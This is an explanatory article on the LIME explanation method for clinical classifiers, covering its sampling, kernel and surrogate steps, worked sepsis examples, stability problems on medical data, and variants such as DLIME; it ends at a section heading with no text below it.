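# LIME for medical data: adapted explanation methods and their testing with clinicians

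## What is LIME and how does it explain one prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. It makes many altered copies of the case, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs. The explanation is a short list of the features that raised or lowered the prediction, each with its coefficient from the simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried it on texts and photographs. It spread quickly to medicine and other fields. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025.

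### Black-box classifiers and the wish for reasons

A clinical classifier takes in a patient's data and returns a probability, such as the patient's risk of developing sepsis. If the classifier is a logistic regression with ten coefficients, a doctor can read the whole model on one page. But a random forest averages the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and a deep neural network may have millions of parameters, so nobody can tell by inspecting the model why one patient got 0.80 and another 0.30. Such a model is usually called a black-box classifier, because users can read its prediction but can't follow its workings. LIME is a post-hoc explanation method, which means that it is separate from the model and explains a prediction after the model has been trained.

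People want reasons for a model's predictions partly because some models have predicted well on the wrong grounds. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In 2018, Zech's group showed that a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on marks peculiar to each hospital rather than on disease in the lungs. In 2015, Caruana's group described a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the model probably did this because asthmatic patients had received the quickest treatment and so did better, and that a hospital using the model to set priorities would have made them wait. Accuracy figures don't reveal such an error when the test patients come from the same hospitals, because the shortcut works on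 them too, but a list of the reasons behind a prediction might.

European law has added some pressure to explain automated decisions. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a clause in the General Data Protection Regulation on explaining the logic behind such decisions, though lawyers disagree about whether the clause is binding.

### The 2016 method and its flu example

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to put it into use. They illustrated the first with a classifier that predicts that a patient has the flu. From the patient's history, LIME picks out sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this short list with what he or she knows about flu and accept or reject the prediction. The example was not tested in a trial, but most later medical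 uses followed the same pattern.

The same paper describes a classifier that had learned to use the patient's ID number, because the number happened to correlate with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. Someone looking at the raw data and predictions would be unlikely to notice this, but a LIME explanation would list "patient ID" near the top.

Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of features in each explanation so that a person could understand it. They used only the classifier's inputs and outputs so that the method would work with any classifier ("model-agnostic"). They required the explanation to match the classifier only near the case being explained ("local"). A curved decision boundary may look nearly straight close to one patient, and a straight line is easy to describe.

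### Step one: choosing the features

The features in the explanation can differ from the numbers the classifier uses. LIME represents the case as a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means a feature is unchanged from the original and 0 means it has been removed or changed. What counts as a feature depends on the data.

In a table of patient data, a feature is a range of values in a numeric column. The LIME software's documentation gives quartiles as the default, so the explanation will refer to "lactate in the highest quarter" rather than just "lactate". For a column of categories, such as sex or type of chest pain, the feature is whether the value matches the patient's. In a text, a feature is the presence of a word, even if the classifier converts words into long vectors of numbers. In an image, it is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels, because a single pixel has no meaning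 to a radiologist. Conventions are less settled for signals such as ECGs, but Knab and colleagues describe using statistics over a moving window, such as averages, trends and differences, as common practice.

Representing an image as patches that are either present or absent limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No combination of patches can show that the tint of the whole picture determined the label. An X-ray classifier that reacted to the overall exposure of the film would pose the same problem.

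### Step two: making perturbed samples

LIME next makes altered copies of the case, called perturbed samples, and runs the classifier on each. In a text, it deletes words or replaces them with a placeholder. In an image, it covers some superpixels with grey or an average colour. The software makes 1,000 copies by default for an image and 5,000 for a table row.

Tables need a more complex method, since LIME cannot simply delete a patient's blood pressure. Garreau and von Luxburg describe how the default software handles a numerical column. It picks one of the four ranges at random, with equal probability, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the range's edges, using the mean and spread of the training data in that range. The copy gets a 1 for that column if the range contains the patient's own value, and a 0 otherwise. The software samples each column independently, so the samples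 do not reflect correlations between columns. Two patients whose values fall in the same ranges for every column get the same sampling scheme, however much they differ within those ranges.

### Step three: weighting the samples and fitting the surrogate

A copy that differs from the patient in one respect is more informative about this patient than a copy that differs in twenty. LIME therefore gives each sample a weight:

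π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here z is the perturbed sample and π(z) is its weight. D is the distance between the sample and the original case x, for example the straight-line distance between their rows of ones and zeros. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows, and exp is the exponential function. An unaltered copy of x has D = 0 and a weight of 1. The weighted samples make up the neighbourhood of the case.

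LIME then fits the surrogate model, the simple stand-in for the classifier near this case. In its linear form it is

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

where z′ is the row of ones and zeros for the sample, d is the number of features, w₀ is the intercept and each remaining w is the coefficient of one feature. LIME chooses these numbers so as to make the weighted squared loss as small as possible:

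L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each sample, f(z) is the classifier's output, typically the probability of one diagnosis, and g(z′) is the surrogate's output. The difference between them is the surrogate's error. LIME squares this error so that large errors count for more and errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. It then multiplies the squared error by the sample's weight and sums the results over all samples (Σ). Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty Ω(g) for complexity, which in their version is infinite if more than K features have nonzero coefficients. In practice, they first select K features and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

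Publications write the kernel slightly differently, so readers can easily make mistakes when comparing settings. Garreau and von Luxburg divide D² by 2ν², where ν is the width, while Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, divide it by the unsquared width. At a width of 1, a sample with one altered feature has a weight of 0.37 under the original formula and 0.61 under Garreau and von Luxburg's. Sources also give different default widths. For a table with d columns, the software documentation gives 0.75 × √d, whereas Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d). Both defaults make the neighbourhood wide. Under Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, a sample that shares no range with the patient still has a weight of 0.41 with the documentation's width and 0.51 with theirs, whatever the number of columns.

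### Step four: showing the coefficients

LIME lists the surrogate's coefficients in order of size. For a table, the software draws them as bars to the left and right of zero. For a text, it colours the words, and for an image, it outlines the superpixels with the largest coefficients. A positive coefficient means the surrogate's output rises when the feature is present. The software also returns R², which measures how much of the variation in the classifier's outputs the surrogate reproduces. Finally, it returns the surrogate's prediction for the patient, which a user can compare with the classifier's.

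A LIME explanation describes the classifier's behavior. A large coefficient for lactate means that the classifier's output depends on lactate for inputs close to this patient's. It is not evidence that lactate causes the illness or that lowering it would help. Padmanabhan and colleagues stress this point for explanation methods in general.

### A worked example with two findings

In this worked example, an invented sepsis classifier uses two findings, high lactate (a blood marker that often rises when tissues are short of oxygen) and low blood pressure. The patient has both, and the classifier's output is 0.80. Two features allow only four possible copies, so LIME can include each one once without random sampling. The squared distance D² is the number of findings removed, and σ² is 1.

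| Copy of the patient | D² | Weight | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate and low blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| High lactate only | 1 | 0.368 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Low blood pressure only | 1 | 0.368 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.135 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The fitted surrogate has an intercept of about 0.09 and coefficients of about 0.45 for lactate and 0.25 for blood pressure. A clinician would see two bars, with the lactate bar nearly twice as long.

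High lactate raises the classifier's output by 0.50 if blood pressure is also low (from 0.30 to 0.80), but by only 0.30 if it is not (from 0.20 to 0.50). A linear surrogate can assign lactate only one effect, so the fit averages the two. The kernel gives a weight of 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, to the comparison nearer to the patient and 27% to the other. The surrogate's lactate effect is therefore 0.73 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.30, or about 0.45. The same weights applied to the two effects of low blood pressure, 0.30 and 0.10, give about 0.25.

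If all four copies have equal weight, the shares become half and half, and the coefficients fall to 0.40 and 0.20. If the kernel width shrinks towards zero, the coefficients rise towards 0.50 and 0.30. The explanation changes with a setting that the clinician does not normally see, even though the patient and classifier stay the same. R² is little help in choosing the width, because the fit is good with both the kernel weights (0.97) and equal weights (0.95). Lactate has a larger coefficient than blood pressure at every width here, but in a record with forty columns, several of them with similar coefficients, shifts of 0.05 could easily reorder the list.

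### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

Three properties come up in nearly every evaluation of LIME, and they are easy to confuse.

Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the classifier does. R², for example, measures it by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's, which requires no human judgment. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested fidelity on classifiers whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on reviews of books and DVDs so that no prediction used more than ten words, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "faithfulness" for a stricter idea, that the explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. A surrogate can reproduce a classifier's outputs while arriving at them in another way, so a high R² does not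 establish faithfulness in this sense.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when LIME is run again on the same case. The sepsis example was perfectly stable because it covered every possible copy. Forty features allow more than a trillion combinations of ones and zeros, and 5,000 random samples cover very few of them. A second run therefore uses different samples and may give different coefficients. Visani and colleagues call explanations stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. They check separately whether the same features appear and whether those features keep the same coefficients.

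Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what a clinician expects, so it depends on the reader as much as on the method. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure plausibility but never fidelity, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

If a classifier has learned to lower the predicted risk for pneumonia patients who also have asthma, an explanation that shows "asthma, −0.10" on every run has fidelity and stability, but a chest physician will find it absurd. A fixed text that names old age and low oxygen for every patient is stable and sounds sensible, but it has no connection with the classifier. If the classifier also depends equally on urea and creatinine, two blood markers of kidney function, and the explanation has room for only one, one run may show urea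 and the next creatinine. Both versions can fit the classifier about equally well and look equally reasonable, but the patient's doctor has received two different reasons for one prediction.

An implausible explanation can be the most useful kind if it has fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing LIME's explanations, which marked the snowy patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students knew what a wolf looks like and the flaw was easy to see, so the result may not hold for a subtle error in a medical scan. A plausible explanation without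 fidelity has the opposite effect, because it gives people no reason to doubt the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg say this may be the worst case when a decision has serious consequences, such as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending.

### SHAP and saliency maps

Medical papers often compare LIME with SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, which in game theory credit each player with their average contribution over every order in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression like LIME's yields exactly these values with a specific kernel in place of LIME's and no complexity penalty.

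A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed these maps from the derivative of the network's score with respect to each pixel. This takes one backward pass but requires access to the network's internals, whereas LIME needs only its outputs.

SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, but LIME coefficients generally do not. For the sepsis patient, with "neither finding" as the baseline, the predicted risk rises by 0.60, from 0.20 to 0.80. SHAP assigns 0.40 of that rise to lactate and 0.20 to blood pressure. LIME's coefficients for the same findings are 0.45 and 0.25, which add up to 0.70 instead of 0.60.

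Padmanabhan and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain a random forest's prediction for one patient from a public heart-disease dataset with 11 clinical features. Both methods gave a positive value to the patient's flat ST slope, a finding from the exercise ECG (+0.19 with LIME and +0.14 with SHAP). They differed on chest pain, which was the largest negative contribution under SHAP (−0.15) but close to zero under LIME (−0.02). LIME's main reason for a low risk was the absence of angina during exercise (−0.13). Both sets of values can be correct by their own definitions, because SHAP compares the patient with the average patient while LIME fits a simple model to cases near the patient. Even so, a clinician who saw only one chart would understand the role of this patient's chest pain differently from one who saw only the other. The demonstration had no separate test set, and Padmanabhan and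 colleagues warn against drawing clinical conclusions from it.

### Early clinical uses

Katuwal and Chen applied LIME to intensive-care data in 2016, the year it was published, and studies on cancer data followed. Visani and colleagues used a version of LIME that sets the kernel width automatically. They tested it with a model of the risk of death over twenty years and a health survey of 14,407 people with 79 features. Ageing from 65 to 66 raised the surrogate's risk score by 3.56 points for one participant, while ageing from 49 to 50 raised it by 0.79 for another. LIME shows this difference because its explanations are local, whereas a single global coefficient for age would have hidden it.

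*Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models to determine prognostic factors from early COVID-19 data* (2021) applied LIME to hospital findings from COVID-19 patients, such as albumin, creatinine, D-dimer and shadows on both lungs. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Application to High-Dimensional Electronic Health Records* (2021) used it on predictions of whether a patient would live or die, weighting each value in the record towards one outcome or the other. *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024) describes further uses, including gait analysis, lung cancer mortality, and the detection of early Parkinson's disease from patients' drawings of spirals and waves.

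The 2025 meta-analysis *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that the dominant explanation methods were SHAP and LIME for structured data and Grad-CAM, a saliency method for image networks, for imaging. The 2026 review *Explainable AI in healthcare* reports much the same pattern, with many studies combining several methods to cross-check their results. However, only 40 (18.8%) of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, also from 2026, used any explanation method, most commonly Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, attributes the repeated use of these few methods to their popularity and finds little systematic comparison behind the choice.

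## Why can standard LIME mislead on medical data?

Most of LIME's failures come from its perturbed samples or from the linear model it fits to them. Medical data expose these weaknesses because laboratory values are correlated, values often become dangerous only past a threshold, and the disease may be rare.

### Repeated runs give different lists

*Green LIME* (2025) lists instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME, and Visani and colleagues trace most of this instability to the method's random sampling.

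The Jaccard distance measures how much two lists of features differ. It is one minus the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one run on a sepsis patient lists lactate, blood pressure, heart rate, age and creatinine, and the next lists lactate, blood pressure, heart rate, urea and temperature. Three features are on both lists and seven are on at least one, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 3/7 = 0.57. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, which here is 3/7, or 0.43. Both measures ignore the order of the features and the sign of their weights. Two runs could list the same five features and have a distance of 0 even if a high temperature raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other.

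In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between repeated runs on two clinical datasets. For the first, they trained a random forest to label breast tumours benign or malignant from 30 measurements, with about 95% accuracy. They ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, using 1,000 samples and listing five features each time, and only three features appeared consistently. For the second, they used a neural network that predicted sepsis from intensive-care records. Each record held 25 measurements per hour for 24 hours, which LIME treated as 600 separate features. The table gives their average Jaccard indices over 20 runs, converted to distances.

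| Features compared | Breast tumour | Sepsis patient 1 | Sepsis patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| First two | 0 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| First three | 0 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| First four | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| First five | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

When the lists contain a single feature, the distance can only be 0 or 1, so the 0.63 in the first row means that 63% of pairs of runs disagreed about the most important reason for the first sepsis patient's prediction. Two lists of five that share only two features have a distance of 0.75, close to that patient's result in the last row. For the tumour, the same two features ranked highest in every run but sometimes swapped places. These figures do not give a general rate of disagreement, because they cover only one tumour and two patients, and the runs used 1,000 samples, a fifth of the software's default for tabular data.

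LIME's feature selection adds to the problem. Zhou and colleagues used the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Their version adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. When two features are almost tied, random variation in the sampling determines which is chosen. For the breast tumour, the mean radius and the worst concave points had nearly equal effects, so either could be selected fifth.

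LIME's stability also depends on the classifier. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), a study from outside medicine, compared LIME's stability on a neural network and on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Across datasets, LIME's stability scores with the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the study's own method. So a hospital that finds LIME stable with one model can't assume it will be stable with the next. Knab and colleagues add that when an explanation changes, the user can't tell whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault.

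### Altered copies that could not be patients

LIME's default software samples each column of a table independently, so its copies can combine values that rarely or never occur together in a patient. Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) rise and fall together, so a patient in the lowest quarter for one is usually in or near the lowest quarter for the other. In LIME's copies, the two values fall in the same quarter only one time in four, and one copy in eight combines a value from the highest quarter of one with a value from the lowest quarter of the other.

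In blood, a chemical equation links pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, so any two of them fix the third. LIME can still produce an altered copy of a patient's record with high carbon dioxide, low bicarbonate and a normal pH, a combination no patient can have.

The classifier returns a probability even for a copy of the patient's record with impossible values. It was trained on nothing similar, so the output depends on how it extrapolates. The kernel does little to correct this, because it counts how many columns have changed and ignores whether the result is possible. A copy in which only the haematocrit has changed is treated as very close to the patient and gets a high weight, even if its haematocrit and haemoglobin contradict each other.

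### Broken sentences in clinical notes

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) showed the same problem in text, where a reader can see it directly, in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They trained a language model, ModernBERT, on 467 discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay had been longer than the group's median. They wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease who had come in with chest pain and breathlessness. LIME made 500 versions of the note by masking random sets of words.

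One version began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease. presented with pain" and ended in fragments. It no longer mentioned the kidneys, the chest or the breathlessness, yet the classifier gave it a probability of 0.778 for a long stay. Of the 500 versions, 86 (17.2%) scored above 0.75, including some with only ten words or word fragments left.

Miok and colleagues give no score for the intact note, so it is unclear how much the masking changed the output. The note also describes a suspected heart attack, while the classifier was trained only on kidney-stone patients, so even the intact version was unusual for it. Still, LIME fits its surrogate to all 500 versions, so the coefficient for "kidney" depends partly on the model's output for fragments that no doctor would write. Masking can also reverse a note's meaning while leaving it fluent, for example by turning "no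 fever" into "fever".

Miok and colleagues collected the ten words that LIME ranked highest in each of 20 real summaries. The most frequent included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out such items, the list showed medical terms such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". Filtering makes an explanation more plausible without improving its fidelity. If the classifier did respond to underscores, the filter would hide this from users who need to know it. LIME also scores words one by one, so a phrase such as "chronic kidney disease" gets three separate coefficients.

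They also deleted the ten words on LIME's list in order of rank and tracked the classifier's confidence. The first one or two deletions usually caused a sharp fall, while deleting random words caused a slower decline, so the top-ranked words did matter to the classifier. Deletions after the third or fourth word changed little, which means that most of the ten words shown to a clinician have almost no influence.

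Miok and colleagues did not measure how much the explanations changed between runs. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, applied LIME to a classifier on a corpus of more than a million cancer pathology reports. The classifier assigns each report a tumour site, a tissue type and three other labels for US cancer registries, and gives no answer when it is too unsure. With the default 5,000 samples, LIME's explanations changed from run to run. Reports could be up to 3,000 words long, and LIME masked each occurrence of a word separately, so the longest reports had fewer than two samples per coefficient.

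Dhaubhadel and colleagues reran LIME on hundreds of reports and found that it needed at least about 50,000 samples per report to give repeatable results. This raised the time for one explanation from a few seconds to a few minutes, so 1,000 explanations would take roughly 80 hours. They switched to a method that uses the network's derivatives, which takes about 50 minutes for the same number but requires access to the network's internals. They judged repeatability by inspection and published no Jaccard distances, so 50,000 is a rule of thumb for long reports rather than a measured threshold.

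### The kernel width can change the sign

In the previous section's sepsis example, changing the kernel width made the coefficients larger or smaller. A stronger interaction can change their sign. In an invented classifier for the risk of death, high blood pressure raises the output by 0.10 for patients without heart failure but lowers it by 0.20 for patients with heart failure, in whom low pressure is often a bad sign. The patient has high blood pressure and no heart failure.

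The kernel from the sepsis example gives 73% of the weight to the comparison without heart failure. The coefficient for high blood pressure is then 0.73 × 0.10 − 0.27 × 0.20, or about +0.02. If all copies have equal weight, it is −0.05. A clinician would read high blood pressure as slightly raising this patient's risk with the first setting, but as lowering it with the second.

Garreau and von Luxburg found such sign changes with the default software on a model trained on wine data. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), describes a feature that disappears from the explanation. The model had ten features but used only two, with the formula 10x₁ − 10x₂, so both mattered equally. At a kernel width of 1, the surrogate's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second fell to zero while the first did not. Each run used 10,000 samples, and the result matched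 the theory, so sampling noise did not cause it.

That earlier analysis weighted the samples by their actual distance from the case. The default software uses the row of ones and zeros instead, and Garreau and von Luxburg later showed that the width then has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model. The vanishing feature is therefore a concern with custom settings, while the sign changes can affect people who use the defaults with a nonlinear classifier. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width to avoid the worst of these effects, but this makes the explanation less local.

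### Thresholds and interactions

LIME's default ranges can hide a threshold in the classifier. Suppose the highest quarter of potassium values starts at 4.5 mmol/L and the classifier's output jumps above 6.0, where dangerous heart rhythms become more likely. Patients at 4.6 and 6.8 are in the same range. If their other columns match too, LIME gives both the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The surrogate also predicts the same risk for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Patients at 4.4 and 4.6 are in different ranges and may get quite different explanations, even though the classifier treats them almost identically.

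A linear surrogate cannot represent two findings that matter only in combination. For example, a classifier for bleeding risk might return 0.60 when a patient takes two interacting drugs and 0.10 when the patient takes one or neither. With the kernel from the sepsis example, each drug gets a coefficient of 0.37. The surrogate then predicts 0.56 for both drugs, 0.20 for one and −0.17 for neither, although a probability can't be negative. A clinician would see two separate risks of equal size. But the classifier adds no risk for either drug alone, and stopping one of the two would lower its output by 0.50 rather than 0.37.

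A more flexible surrogate can represent such patterns, but it may be less stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested several surrogates on eight datasets, including breast cancer and diabetes. It describes linear surrogates as very stable but too simple, and more expressive ones as better fitting but more likely to vary between runs. A stability test on its own could therefore favour a surrogate that makes the same mistake every time. Zhou and colleagues' method made the lists for their sepsis network far more stable, but they doubt that a linear model with a few features suits a network trained on measurements over time.

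### Rare diseases leave few informative samples

A classifier for a rare disease gives a low probability to almost everyone, including most of LIME's copies. For example, a classifier might return 0.90 for adrenal insufficiency when sodium, glucose and blood pressure are all in the lowest quarter and potassium is in the highest, and close to zero otherwise. LIME picks each range with probability one in four, so on average one copy in 256 has all four findings, or about 20 in 5,000. With a fifth finding in the pattern, the number drops to about five.

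The coefficients then depend on a handful of samples and are misleadingly small. With equal weights, each of the four findings gets a coefficient of about 0.014, and the surrogate predicts a risk of 0.05 for a patient whose risk is 0.90 according to the classifier. The software returns both predictions, so a user who compares them would notice the failure, but it isn't visible in the bar chart alone.

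Rarity also affects the ranges. If 1% of the training patients have the disease, they make up at most 4% of the patients in any quarter. LIME samples from a bell curve fitted to everyone in the quarter, so it seldom produces the extreme values typical of the disease.

Zhou and colleagues used intensive-care data in which 1,221 of 15,309 patients developed sepsis, and they trained their network on equal numbers of patients with and without it. Classifiers can be much weaker on uncommon classes. Before Dhaubhadel and colleagues let their model abstain, it recognised 93.5% of lung adenocarcinomas but only 38.3% of the lung tumours outside the four most common types. Neither study tested LIME separately on rare classes, so the argument that it can mislead on them is based on how its sampling works.

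### What the coefficients settle on

More samples reduce the noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients for a table settle on fixed values, which they can calculate. When the kernel is very wide, their formula for column j simplifies to

βⱼ = E[f(x) | column j in the patient's range] − E[f(x) | column j in another range]

where E is the average over the perturbed samples and f(x) is the classifier's output. The coefficient compares copies that share the patient's range with copies that do not, and averages over every combination of the other columns. The formula is a good approximation whenever the default width is large. In that case LIME says more about the classifier's average behaviour than about its behaviour near this patient.

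LIME has some reassuring theoretical properties. Any column that the classifier ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from noise. If the classifier is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the classifier's own, but the proportion depends on where the range containing the patient's value lies among the column's other ranges.

Suppose a classifier adds 0.01 to the risk for each year of age, and the average ages in the four ranges are 45, 55, 65 and 75. A patient in the oldest range gets a LIME coefficient of 0.01 × (75 − 55) = 0.20, because the other three ranges average 55. A patient in the next range down gets 0.01 × (65 − 58.3) = 0.07. Age looks three times as important for the first patient as for the second, although each year adds the same risk for both. With five ranges averaging 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, a patient in the middle range gets a coefficient of zero. In an experiment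 with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing from four ranges to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows, and finds the explanations meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that with smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients is a saliency method that adds up a model's derivatives along a path from a reference image to the real one. These results do not establish how LIME behaves on complicated clinical networks.

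### Tiny weights in image explanations

The theory for tables works best with a wide kernel. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) studied the narrow default width for images, 0.25. If a chest X-ray has 20 superpixels, a copy with one covered gets a weight of exp(−1/0.25²) = e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. A typical copy has half its superpixels covered and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one superpixel covered, so a run with 1,000 copies will probably contain none of these.

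These weights cause instability because the software uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients, λ Σ wⱼ², to the weighted squared loss. The penalty's strength, λ, is 1 by default. When every weight π(z) is almost zero, the loss is tiny, so minimising the total shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Their order then depends on which copies the run happened to draw.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds for each. At the default width, the lists of the top 20 superpixels from different seeds had a Jaccard distance of about 0.6, even with more than 2,000 samples. The surrogate's R² was close to zero. Removing the weights made the lists more stable, which supports their account of the cause. They ran no tests on medical images. The size of the effect also depends on the distance measure. With cosine distance, which is never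 above 1 here, the copy with half its superpixels covered would have a weight of about 0.25.

Their remedy, GLIME, builds the weights into the sampling. LIME keeps each superpixel with a probability of one half. One version of GLIME instead keeps it with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the width, and gives every copy the same weight. Tan and colleagues proved that this version converges to the same coefficients as LIME, and in their tests it gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples. At a width of 1, it keeps each superpixel 73% of the time. At 0.25, however, it covers a superpixel only about once in nine million draws, so nearly every copy would be the intact image. Explanations from such copies can be very stable but contain almost no information about what the classifier responds to. Another version of GLIME adds random noise to the image instead of covering patches, which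 keeps the samples close to the original without relying on a reference colour.

### Why a fixed random seed does not help

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. If a hospital fixes the seed, LIME draws the same samples every time and the Jaccard distance between repeated runs on a patient falls to 0, but nothing else about the explanation improves. For the first sepsis patient in Zhou and colleagues' test, 63% of pairs of runs disagreed about the top feature. Fixing the seed would keep one of those answers and hide the rest, and there is no reason to think the one it keeps is closest to the classifier.

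Running LIME with many seeds shows how much its explanations vary. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each example because of this instability. Averaging many runs, or using many more samples in one run, removes most of the noise. But the result approaches the values that Garreau and von Luxburg calculated, which are still flawed. The patients with potassium at 4.6 and 6.8 would still get the same explanation, and the two interacting drugs would still look like separate risks.

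DLIME, a variant for patient records, uses real training patients instead of random samples, but Visani and colleagues warn that it may fit the classifier badly where there are few such patients. A fixed seed is still useful for record-keeping, because if a doctor's decision is later disputed, an investigator with the same model, data and settings can reproduce the explanation the doctor saw.

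## How has LIME been changed for patient records?

Most variants for tables of patient data change one of LIME's steps and keep the rest. DLIME replaces the perturbed samples with real patients, OptiLIME tunes the kernel width, and ALIME measures distance differently. gLIME, BayLIME and SurvLIME each replace the ordinary linear regression. All six appeared between 2019 and 2021, and most were meant to make explanations more stable.

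### DLIME: real patients in place of random samples

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) is a deterministic version of LIME for computer-aided diagnosis, designed to give the same explanation on every run. It first groups the training patients using hierarchical clustering. Each patient starts as a separate cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one remains. The merges form a tree, and cutting it where the gap between successive merges is widest gives the number of clusters. That number was two for all three datasets in the 2019 test.

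DLIME explains a prediction for a new patient without any random steps. It finds the most similar training patient by straight-line distance over all the features and uses that patient's cluster. Zafar and Khan tried letting several neighbours vote on the cluster, but it made no difference. DLIME then fits a linear regression to everyone in the cluster and gives the coefficients as the explanation.

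Using real patients also avoids impossible records. A training patient's haemoglobin and haematocrit are consistent because they come from the same person. But when two features always change together, a regression can't separate their effects on the classifier's output. One widely used breast cancer dataset, for example, records the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which all measure size. LIME's artificial samples can change the radius without changing the perimeter. Real nuclei don't vary this way, but these samples show which of the two the classifier responds to.

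### The ten-run test

Zafar and Khan used three public datasets, on breast cancer, liver disease (583 patients) and hepatitis (155 patients, 80 with complete records). They trained a random forest and a small neural network on 80% of each dataset. Then they picked one test patient per dataset at random, ran LIME and DLIME ten times each, and averaged the Jaccard distances between the resulting lists of features.

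| Dataset | Classifier | LIME | DLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 9.43% | 0 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 57.95% | 0 |
| Liver disease | Random forest | 17.87% | 0 |
| Liver disease | Neural network | 55.00% | 0 |
| Hepatitis | Random forest | 16.46% | 0 |
| Hepatitis | Neural network | 39.04% | 0 |

LIME was much less stable on the neural networks than on the forests. DLIME was bound to score zero because it has no random step and so gives the same result on every run. The zeros show that the code ran as intended, but they don't measure fidelity.

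*Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), a longer article by the same authors, reports the same six LIME figures to the second decimal, but describes them as averages over every patient in the test sets. Such averages are very unlikely to match the results for single patients in all six cases, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong, and the figures should count as one test. A smaller discrepancy is that the 2019 paper describes 699 patients in the breast cancer data and the 2021 article 569. According to Zafar and Khan's code repository, the data came with the scikit-learn software, which supplies the 569-patient version.

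### Does DLIME explain the classifier at all?

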